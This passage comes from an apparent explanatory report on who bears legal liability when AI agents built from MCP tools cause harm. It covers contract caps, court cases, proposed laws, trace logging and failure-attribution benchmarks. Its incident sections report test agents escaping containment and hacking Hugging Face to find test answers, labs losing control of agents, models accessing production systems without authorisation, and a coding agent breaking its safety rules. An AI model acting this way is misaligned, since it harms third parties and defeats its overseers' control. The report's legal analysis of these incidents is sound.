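Vendors have a reasonable case for disclaiming other people's tools. The AI company didn't choose the volunteer's server, can't inspect the copy on the wholesaler's computer and doesn't know what the wholesaler connected it to. It receives 6,000 euros a year from this use of its model, so covering one misdirected payment would cost it more than six years of that revenue. If vendors had to cover every tool, they would probably raise prices or allow only tools they had tested, and customers would lose much of the choice that MCP gives them. Mack reports a further argument, that rigid warranties are hard to enforce because AI output is probabilistic.

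Customers can reply that vendors control more than these clauses suggest. The host maker decides how tool results enter the model's context and what an employee sees before approving a payment, and it hears about errors from many customers. If it runs a directory, it also chooses which tools to promote. Even if a model's output is probabilistic, a vendor could measure how often the model copies account numbers correctly and promise a minimum rate. Mack suggests tying warranties to such performance measures, with remedies like service credits if the product falls short.

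The disclaimers are easiest to defend in variant A, where the fault lay in a program that neither vendor wrote or chose, and much harder in variant B, where the vendor's own product failed. A fairer contract would treat the two cases separately and give the wholesaler access to the host's log as evidence.

Customers with bargaining power get better terms. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) compared standard contracts written by vendors with those written by customers. Vendors capped liability in 97% of their contracts, and about half of those caps were 12 months' fees. Only 47% of the customers' contracts had a cap, and over 70% of those caps were at least as high as all the fees paid. But almost 93% of negotiated agreements had a cap, so even strong customers rarely avoid one.

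The wholesaler is unlikely to change an AI company's standard terms, but it might persuade the software company to accept liability for payment errors up to three years' fees. That would be 36,000 euros, which would cover most of the loss. The wholesaler would also need the software company to promise that its host will compare account numbers with the supplier records, because otherwise the wholesaler might have no breach to claim for.

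## When do courts and legislatures blame the model maker or the deployer?

If no contract covers a loss, an American court has to rely on general rules that judges developed for people and ordinary products. The AI cases so far mostly involve one company and one system rather than a chain of tools from different suppliers, but they give some idea of which facts lead a court to blame the model maker or the deployer.

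The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the business that deployed an AI agent authorised the agent's actions. It thinks they are unlikely to treat an AI system as a legal actor in its own right. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises the firm's analysis.

### A business answers for what its system tells customers

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay.

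In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and because Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The tribunal rejected this argument and also held that a customer need not check one part of a company's website against another.

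The decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada was the only defendant, and the decision didn't address whether the company that supplied the chatbot shared the blame. A German court took a similar view in June 2026 when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users can check the answers. Google was both the model maker and the deployer, so the court didn't have to choose between them.

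Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, since a company is bound by the contracts its human agents sign. American contract law already comes close to this. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions.

### A software vendor can be its client's agent

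By contrast, *Mobley v. Workday* supports holding the vendor responsible. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that its customers made the hiring decisions.

In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Mobley v. Workday continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Federal discrimination laws count an employer's agents as employers, and Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting applicants. The judge distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter candidates by the employer's own criteria. In May 2025 she allowed other older applicants to join the age claim. No court appears to have decided whether the software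 discriminated.

This distinction could matter for tool servers. If the hotel group in the recruitment example had bought its ranking server from a vendor, that vendor would look much like Workday. The volunteer's CV parser is closer to the spreadsheet, because it extracts information and another program does the scoring. But the theory depends on how discrimination statutes define an employer, so it doesn't automatically apply to an agent that pays invoices or deletes files.

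### When is an AI application a product?

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy, Sewell Setzer, who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. In May 2025 the judge let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas the chatbots expressed.

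The judge also let a claim continue against Google as a component maker. Garcia alleged that Google had substantially participated in building its model into the app, which is one of the two ways a component maker can become liable. An AI company that only sells access to a model through a standard interface has a better defence, unless the model itself is defective.

The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no jury decided the case. A month earlier, Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by defence lawyers, had noted that no court had yet ruled on liability in the chatbot cases. Most states therefore still haven't settled whether a model is a product. Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter liability, complains that developers use this uncertainty to resist claims, and use contracts to pass responsibility to deployers who can't test or repair the model.

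Product law usually judges a design at the time of sale, a test that is hard to apply to AI systems. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that these systems may change after release, so a chatbot that was safe at launch can become harmful later. An MCP agent can change in this way without new training if a server operator rewrites a tool description.

### Negligence and the problem of shared control

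If a court doesn't treat the agent as a defective product, the claimant can still sue for negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss through that failure. Law professor Ryan Calo, interviewed for Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. Claimants would then have to show what was wrong with a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. This is hard while the industry has few settled norms, although Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct that seems reasonable today may look careless once standards are settled.

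Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that claimants don't always need to open the "black box". If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone. That inference is fairly safe because one company usually controls how the car drives. If an MCP agent pays the wrong account, a court might just as readily infer that somebody was careless, but the wrong payment wouldn't show whether it was the AI company, the software company or the server author. Lior thinks leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies whose hosting or deployment choices contributed.

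### California bars one excuse

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to model makers, host makers and deployers. It would have barred Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

However, the law creates no new claim and doesn't determine which of these defendants is liable. They can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. Because they can no longer blame the agent, they will probably blame each other. The law doesn't seem to cover whoever wrote an ordinary tool server that contains no AI, so the volunteer could still argue that the model acted unpredictably.

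### Why do hacking laws fit agents badly?

Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, depends on what a person intended. Several of its offences require someone to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Under one of them, the person need only cause the resulting damage recklessly, but the access must still be intentional.

Axios describes an Australian incident in which blame is hard to assign. A user asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user may never have considered hacking, and the developer presumably did not know the class existed. A human assistant who did the same would have had the required intention, but software has no mental state that a court can recognise.

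Prosecutors could sometimes get around this. Somebody who tells an agent to break into a computer has the required intent, and so perhaps does a company that keeps running an agent after learning that it is attacking strangers. The Ninth Circuit's August ruling on Perplexity creates a further problem for claims against model makers, because the judges thought the customer, rather than the AI company, had probably gained access.

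### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment meant to have no open connection to the internet. The agents got out and, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test.

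California alleges in its complaint that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models, data or applications. OpenAI said the incident hadn't affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

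Within weeks, by 30 September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). More than a dozen state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

Bonta didn't rely on proving that anybody intended the break-in. He brought two kinds of claim:

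- **Unfair competition.** He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.
- **Public nuisance.** He argues that developing such models without adequate safeguards endangers rights that the whole community shares, and wants a court to order changes.

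*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability would be a central point in a negligence claim too.

The nuisance claim is the less certain of the two. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a similar claim against former makers of lead paint because they had promoted it for homes while knowing it was dangerous. But Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend public nuisance law to an opioid manufacturer's marketing. OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed a particular company rather than the public, and Bonta can answer that the next target might be a hospital or a power grid.

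The penalties under the unfair competition law are 2,500 dollars for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be

80 × 2 × 2,500 = 400,000 dollars,

which is very little for OpenAI. The figure would be far higher if the court counted every Californian whom a misleading statement reached. The penalties would go to public funds, so Hugging Face would need its own claim to recover its costs. Bonta has also asked for restitution and for OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and the court-ordered changes may matter more than the penalties.

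OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that California had singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its strengthened safeguards. His complaint about selective enforcement is reasonable, but it is a weaker defence to negligence because a court can find a whole industry's practice careless, as one did in the tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper*.

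The parties still disagree about what OpenAI should have foreseen in the Hugging Face break-in, which precautions were reasonable and whether existing law covers the harm. They disagree even though responsibility should be easier to assign than in the payment case. OpenAI made the models, ran the agents and designed the environment that failed to contain them, and no volunteer or outside deployer came between OpenAI and the harm. Investigators also know whose agents did it. Since that knowledge hasn't ended the disagreement, better logs would settle only part of a dispute over an MCP agent.

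Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, Kovacs reports. The answer could affect Anthropic itself, because its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' production systems during security tests, according to a law firm's alert (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). *AI Gone Rogue* considers whether such incidents expose companies to claims under the hacking law.

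### Is there really nobody to hold liable?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Bloomberg, quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

The gap in liability arises because the AI agent performs the act, while any intention belongs to the people who build or use it. When an employee commits a wrong at work, the employer is often liable too, even if it was careful, because the law attributes the employee's wrong to the employer. An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't commit a wrong in this sense, so there is no wrong to attribute to the company. The victim must instead show that the company itself was at fault. If the company took reasonable care and the agent caused harm anyway, the victim may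 get nothing.

Weil's point is strongest for criminal law and for civil claims that require intent. It is weaker where a company was careless or made misleading promises, as Bonta alleges OpenAI did. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, shares the concern about intent but is more optimistic about civil courts. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that, at a Senate hearing on 30 September, he said state tort law and federal consumer protection law could both provide accountability, and praised the common law as flexible enough for new situations. He still recommended that Congress let victims of agents' cyberattacks sue developers and deployers under the hacking law, and that it impose strict liability for serious injury or death, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

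The industry has favoured common safety standards over wider liability. OpenAI told Roll Call that it supports federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", and after California sued, it called for standards covering the entire industry. Standards could prevent some attacks, and they would give courts a clearer measure of reasonable care. But they wouldn't compensate someone harmed by an agent when the company had complied with them. That is the case that concerns Weil. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, accused AI executives of admitting that their products are out of control and then denying responsibility.

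### The administration prefers lawsuits to new rules

The Trump administration also favors relying on liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, has argued that existing liability law works better than new regulation.

This position assumes that existing law reaches the right people, which Weil and Ohm both partly doubt. "Creators" is also ambiguous for an MCP agent, since the AI company, the software company and the volunteer each created something the agent used. Similarly, a joint commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" but doesn't cover failures between two companies' products. President Trump called the commitment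 "morally binding", which suggests nobody can enforce it in court.

After Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to police during testing, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies on 9 October to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. So the administration wants companies to act before anyone sues, though Stanciuc mentions no penalty for ignoring the instruction.

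Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objects to treating agents as independent actors. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he promised at a Reuters event on 25 September to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed someone's instructions. He suggested using the FTC's existing powers, including those it applies to companies that fail to disclose data breaches.

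Ferguson's factual claim doesn't fit every incident. OpenAI's agents bypassed controls meant to isolate them, and in the PocketOS deletion a coding agent broke its written safety rules while staying within the access it had. In both cases people gave the software its access, so these examples weaken his factual claim more than his legal conclusion.

Ferguson's view would also limit model makers' liability. In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, he dissented from a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a company selling a product with lawful and unlawful uses breaks the law only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will misuse the product. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. Under this approach, the volunteer who published an invoice server in good faith would face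 little legal risk, but a vendor that falsely advertised a server as secure could face FTC action. As Brinsa notes, Ferguson's remarks are not law, and any real case would depend on its facts.

### Three federal bills

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Hawley's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, concerns the liability of "AI agent operators and developers" for hacking. In his announcement, Murphy promises to make developers put safety first or "Face Prison Time". *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the most detailed account of the two tests. A few days later, Representative Lori Trahan released her draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

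An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley, would apply product liability to AI systems generally. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on developers and deployers. None of the three bills has become law.

| Bill | Who would be liable? | Under what standard? | Do the published descriptions mention tool suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|
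| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Operators: they knew the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers: they knew or should have known it could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | No |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | Strict liability, even if they took reasonable care | No |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or misuse a system | Negligent design or warnings, breach of an express warranty, or strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect | No, but its definition of AI could include some tools |

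Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, an operator is liable only if it knew of the danger, but a developer can be liable if it should have known. Before the announcement, Hawley described the bill as covering *reckless* design, which is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable safeguards. The difference matters because the bill carries criminal as well as civil penalties, and ordinary carelessness is rarely punished with prison.

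Under this bill, OpenAI could hardly defend itself over the Hugging Face incident by denying it knew its models might hack, since it was testing their ability to do so. It could still argue that its safeguards were reasonable. Trahan's draft would remove that argument too, leaving mainly the questions of what the agents did and what harm followed.

The proposed AI LEAD Act would push claims further towards developers. A deployer could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The firm says the bill defines AI systems broadly, covering software and tools that use algorithms to make or assist in decisions, even inside larger systems. A server that ranks job applicants would probably qualify as an AI system, and its author as a developer. An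 invoice reader that only copies out an account number probably wouldn't qualify.

### Variants B and C under these rules

Suppose again that American law governs the payment case. In variant B, where the model used an old account number, the wholesaler remains responsible to its supplier, much as Air Canada was to Moffatt.

The wholesaler's own claim against the AI company is harder. *Mobley* doesn't help because no discrimination law is involved. *Garcia* concerned a death, but the wholesaler lost only money, and the economic loss rule will probably bar both product liability and negligence claims for that loss. California makes an exception for some parties with a special relationship, but an AI company that has never heard of the wholesaler is unlikely to have one with it.

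If the negligence claim survived, AB 316 would stop the AI company from blaming the model's autonomy. The company could still blame the wholesaler's employee, who approved a payment in which the two account numbers visibly differed. If a jury assigned the wholesaler 30% of the fault for this, the wholesaler would recover at most 70% of its loss, or 28,000 euros, from the AI company and perhaps the software company.

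In variant C, if the error came from the model, a jury might assign 60% of the fault to the wholesaler for turning off the approval step. In California, the wholesaler could still recover the remaining 40%, or 16,000 euros. In most other states it would get nothing, because a claimant who is mostly to blame can't recover. If the error came from the invoice server instead, the AI company would have a good defence, and the wholesaler would have only its weak claim against the volunteer.

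The proposed federal laws wouldn't clearly change either result. The Hawley-Murphy bill wouldn't apply because the agent used a valid token and didn't hack anything. Trahan's draft is aimed at harm to third parties, and the wholesaler may not count as one because it was itself using the agent.

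## What evidence shows which party's component failed?

A jury can't sensibly divide the blame for the 40,000 euros without evidence of where the wrong account number came from, and that evidence may be spread across four parties' records.

### Who holds which records?

| Party | What its records can show | How long it keeps them | Who can get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The context it received and the model's output | Often a few weeks, sometimes not at all | Its customer, if the contract allows; a court |
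| Host | The user's request, tool results, proposed calls and approvals | As long as the host maker or deployer chooses | Whoever runs the host; its customers, if the contract allows; a court |
| Tool server | Inputs, results, errors and the version that ran | As long as the operator chooses | The operator; a court |
| Underlying service | What actually changed, such as money leaving an account | Often years | The account holder; authorities; a court |

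The underlying service is the system behind the tool, such as the bank's payment system. MCP sets no minimum period for keeping any of these records. When a program used OpenAI's models in 2025, OpenAI normally kept the inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, and some business customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. EU rules against money laundering require banks to keep transaction records for five years after a customer leaves. Records showing that the money left will therefore usually be kept longer than records showing how the agent chose the account.

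A court can override a deletion schedule. In *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a US judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. That duty ended in September 2025.

The wholesaler runs the invoice server and can read any log it keeps, but the volunteer may never have written logging code. The wholesaler has no contract with the AI company, so it would have to get that company's records through the software company or in court. American litigants can demand documents from companies outside the case, but courts in many European countries have narrower powers to order such disclosure. The wholesaler should ask the others involved to preserve their records as soon as it notices the loss.

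### How do trace identifiers link the records?

Separate logs are hard to match because the bank may have handled thousands of payments in the same minute, and the AI company may identify a request only by its own internal number. MCP's request IDs don't solve this, because they only pair a reply with its request. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) allows a sender to reuse an ID once the reply has arrived.

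A trace identifier is a number that one program creates at the start of a job and every later program passes on. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, defines a common format for it called Trace Context. The MCP specification gives this example:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two digits give the version of the format. The long number identifies the whole job and stays the same throughout. The shorter number identifies the operation that sent this request. Each program records its work as a "span", with a start time, an end time and the operation that triggered it. The links between operations show the order of events even if the bank's clock runs three seconds behind the host's.

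The final 01 means the sender may have recorded its part. Many companies record only a sample of their traffic to save money, so a payment that goes wrong may have no trace.

The July 2026 version of MCP standardized where these numbers go. Some developers were already putting them in a request's `_meta` field, which holds extra information about the message. SEP-414, a proposal published by Model Context Protocol, reserves three names in that field. `traceparent` holds the number above, `tracestate` holds data for particular tracing products, and `baggage` carries other labels to later programs. According to the proposal, traces would break if some kits used a different name for the same field.

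The trace fields are still optional, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists SEP-414 among the minor changes. But the same version of the protocol removed sessions, which had let a remote server group a client's requests under a shared ID. This makes the fields more useful, because a server may now be unable to link two requests from the same job unless the host adds a trace identifier or some other label.

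A shared trace identifier would help show that repeated requests came from one instruction. If the connection breaks before the bank's reply arrives, a host that wants the reply must send the request again under a new ID, and the bank may then hold two orders for 40,000 euros.

A software kit can support tracing without recording anything. In March, Kludex (2026), a member of the MCP project, submitted code that adds tracing to the official Python kit, but it saves nothing until a developer connects a recording tool. The Ruby kit passes the fields on unchanged and leaves recording to the developer, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*.

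Companies can also record traffic on their own networks. Since July, requests to remote servers have had to name the tool in a header, a label outside the main message. According to the Model Context Protocol Blog, a gateway, a program that all the traffic passes through, can read this label without opening the message. The wholesaler could use this to log every call to the bank independently of the host, but not calls to the invoice server, because that server and the host communicate inside one computer.

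### What does OpenTelemetry leave out?

Identifiers link the records, but the parties also need to describe events in the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes naming rules for this purpose. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating and using agents, with fields for the agent's name and version, the model and the conversation. The rules still had "Development" status in an April 2026 copy, so they could change.

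Under these rules, messages to and from the model are recorded only if developers turn recording on, because the messages are likely to contain personal data. The database company Greptime (2026) gives the same warning about OpenTelemetry's add-on for OpenAI's models. A trace with the default settings might therefore show that the agent called the payment tool at 10:02 but leave out the account number. That would be enough to find a slow server but not to tell variant A from variant B.

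The names and versions in a trace also need checking, because hosts and servers report their own. Under the Model Context Protocol, developers should not rely on them for security decisions. A server could falsely report the name of a trusted one. A fingerprint of the installed program, a short code computed from its contents, would be better evidence of which version ran.

### The payment case as a log

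Suppose every party records the same trace identifier and the full contents of each call. The supplier's real account number ends in 11, the other company's number in variant A ends in 47, and the number from the older invoice in variant B ends in 62.

| Entry | Event | Who has a record | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:03, employee orders the payment | Host | Yes | Yes | Yes |
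| 2 | 10:02:05, host requests the invoice | Host, invoice server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 10:02:06, server returns an account number | Host, invoice server | **47** | **11** | As in A or B |
| 4 | 10:02:09, model proposes the payment | Host, AI company | 47 | 62 | As in A or B |
| 5 | 10:02:10, host checks its approval rule | Host | Approval needed | Approval needed | **Not needed** |
| 6 | 10:02:41, employee approves | Host | Yes | Yes | No entry |
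| 7 | 10:02:42, host sends the payment order | Host, bank | 47 | 62 | As in A or B |
| 8 | 10:02:43, bank reports the payment made | Host, bank | 47 | 62 | As in A or B |

(In variant C, the last two entries come about half a minute earlier, because nobody has to approve the payment.)

Entry 3 distinguishes variant A from variant B, and entry 5 identifies variant C. A trace can establish the order of events and what each program received and returned, but someone still has to compare entry 3 with the original invoice to show that 47 is wrong.

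Entry 3 also does not prove that the volunteer's code is at fault, since someone at the wholesaler may have filed the wrong invoice under that number. The wholesaler can check by running the same version of the server on the same file, because an ordinary program like this one will usually produce the same error again.

Repeating the model's step is less conclusive because a model can give different answers to the same context. If it picks the old account number once in 1,000 attempts, 100 repeats have only about a 10% chance of showing the error. The AI company may also have withdrawn that version of the model by then.

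The trace shows that the older invoice was in the context, which makes confusion a plausible cause, but it doesn't establish why the model chose 62. An engineer could test this by removing that invoice and checking whether the error becomes rarer. The model's own explanation is weaker evidence, because the model generates it after the fact and it may not describe what happened.

Authority is also hard to establish from a trace. Entry 6 shows that somebody using the employee's account clicked "approve", but not whether the employee was allowed to approve 40,000 euros. In variant C, entry 5 shows which rule applied, but the wholesaler would need the history of the host's settings to see who changed that rule. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* similarly criticises OpenTelemetry's rules for identifying the software that ran but not who authorised it to act.

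Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes platform, proposes sending, along with the trace, the identifier of the user who delegated authority. This would give investigators a user to start from, but the identifier could be incorrect or deliberately falsified by the program that fills in the field.

### What if the host's log is missing?

Suppose the software company deleted the host's log before anyone noticed the loss. No other party recorded entries 5 and 6, so nobody could prove from the remaining logs whether an employee approved the payment. Variant C would then look the same as the other two, and a jury would have to rely on the employee's memory or on an old copy of the host's settings.

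The wholesaler might still find out whether the server or the model caused the error. The host sent the invoice server's result to the AI company as part of the model's context, so the AI company's copy would show both 3 and 4. But if the company deleted that copy after 30 days and the volunteer's program kept no log, the wholesaler can only rerun the invoice server. An answer of 47 would point to variant A, but an answer of 11 would be ambiguous if the wholesaler had updated the server in the meantime.

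Losing the bank's log would do less damage, because the host has its own copy of what it sent and received. But the software company that wrote the host might be a defendant, and the wholesaler might be able to edit the host's log, so the bank's record of entry 7 is a valuable check on both of them.

### Can software find the party at fault?

Reading long logs by hand is slow, so researchers are trying to get language models to do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, a set of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of the failures came from teams of agents assembled by an algorithm and 58 from one hand-built system.

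Zhang and colleagues looked for the "decisive error" in each failure. A step qualifies if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest is the decisive error. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the failures, almost half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

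The researchers then tested three ways of using a language model to investigate failures. It could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly narrow the search to the half it judged to contain the error. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for finding the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time. On the hand-built system, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time.

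These figures are now out of date. Later in 2025, *RAFFLES* reported a method that found both the right agent and the right step in over 43% of the algorithm-generated cases and over 20% of the hand-built ones.

Research in 2026 has moved to larger and more varied tests. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Its creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept those that then failed, so they know which change caused each failure. This is a clear improvement on asking experts to judge afterwards, but inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make by themselves.

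Newer methods also use more of a log's structure. *DeFA* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps, and *BLADE* (2026) examines how agents use information. BLADE's tests include natural and inserted errors and withhold the correct answer to the task. A payment dispute would usually be easier to investigate, because investigators know which account should have received the money.

Good scores on these benchmarks may not carry over to agents with components from several companies. The tests provide a record of the whole run, whereas the wholesaler may have only two of the four logs. The task is also usually to identify which *agent* made the mistake. In variant A the fault lies in a tool server, and in variant C somebody changed the approval rule before the run began, so no step in the log would be the right answer.

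The earliest-error rule is also a poor guide to legal responsibility. In variant B, both the model's choice at entry 4 and the employee's approval at entry 6 are decisive, because correcting either would have saved the money. The rule attributes the failure only to the model, while a jury might blame both. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses part of this problem by letting experts label the same failure from several perspectives. An engineer could reasonably use an automatic investigator to decide where to look first, but a court would still need to see the entries themselves.

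### Would verified identities and signed records help?

A log can identify a component without identifying the party responsible for it. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that even perfect logs can't connect a harmful action to the responsible developer unless each agent has a verifiable identity. This is a fair description of a server from an anonymous author, but it overstates the problem for the payment case, where the wholesaler knows the bank and the software company from its contracts.

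In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose an identity system with three parts. A biometric check, such as a fingerprint scan, ensures only the owner can start the agent. A blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, records which person the agent belongs to. The agent also produces a cryptographic proof that it is running the registered program, without revealing the code. Lin and colleagues report that checking a proof takes milliseconds, although producing one generally takes far more computing than running the program.

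In the payment case, this system would prove that the wholesaler's agent ran the expected software, which nobody disputes. It would be more useful against impostors. If npm had required verified identities, the victims of postmark-mcp might have found the thief, but some honest volunteers would probably have stopped publishing.

A party can also edit its log after a dispute begins. Digital signatures address this, because if the bank signs every reply, anyone can later detect a change to it. But a signature doesn't make the contents true, and a faulty invoice server would sign the wrong account number. That server also runs on the wholesaler's computer, so the wholesaler would control the signing key and could sign false records. The software company would therefore have good reason to ask for other evidence.

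### Objections to keeping more

Privacy is the most serious objection to fuller logs. A complete log of the hotel group's recruitment agent would contain every applicant's CV, and anyone who stole the log would get them all. The GDPR also requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it. The `baggage` field adds a smaller risk, because it can carry labels about a person to other companies' servers.

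Logs can also contain company secrets. The host's log contains the software company's instructions to the model, and the bank's log might reveal how it detects fraud. One compromise is for each party to keep the contents of its log private and share only a cryptographic fingerprint of them. If a court later orders disclosure, the other side can check that the contents match the fingerprint. The parties would have to mix in a secret random value before computing the fingerprint, because account numbers are predictable enough for an outsider to guess one and test it against the fingerprint.

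The cost depends on who is paying. If each payment produces 200 kilobytes of records, the wholesaler's 2,000 payments a year come to

2,000 × 200 = 400,000 kilobytes,

or about 400 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. Securing and searching the records takes more money, and an AI company that handles billions of requests has a much larger bill. Recording the tool inputs, tool results and approvals for large payments seems well worth the cost, since entries 3 to 6 are enough to tell the three variants apart.

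### What logs does the AI Act require?

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article lists exact contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It doesn't mention tool calls, although a provider could hardly monitor an agent without records of them.

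Article 19 requires the AI Act provider to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Article 21 also lets an authority with a good reason demand the provider's logs.

These duties start with the rest of the high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 or, for regulated products, 2 August 2028.

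The logging duties probably won't cover the payment agent. They will cover the hotel group's recruitment agent, but each company must keep only the logs it controls. The hotel group controls the logs of its host, CV parser and ranking server. It doesn't control the logs of the calendar company, which has no logging duty because it is neither a provider nor a deployer.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short compared with the time people have to sue. Under the Product Liability Directive, for example, an injured person generally has three years from the day they know of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A company that deletes its logs after seven months hasn't breached the minimum, so the claimant may lose both the evidence and the presumption that a missing mandatory log would have triggered.

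## How do incident records name the responsible party?

Few people see an agent's logs, so most learn about a failure from news reports, company statements and public databases. After an agent deleted a small company's database in April 2026, these sources differed noticeably on who was responsible.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, it had Cursor, Anysphere's coding agent, working in its staging environment, a test copy where developers try out changes. Cursor was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

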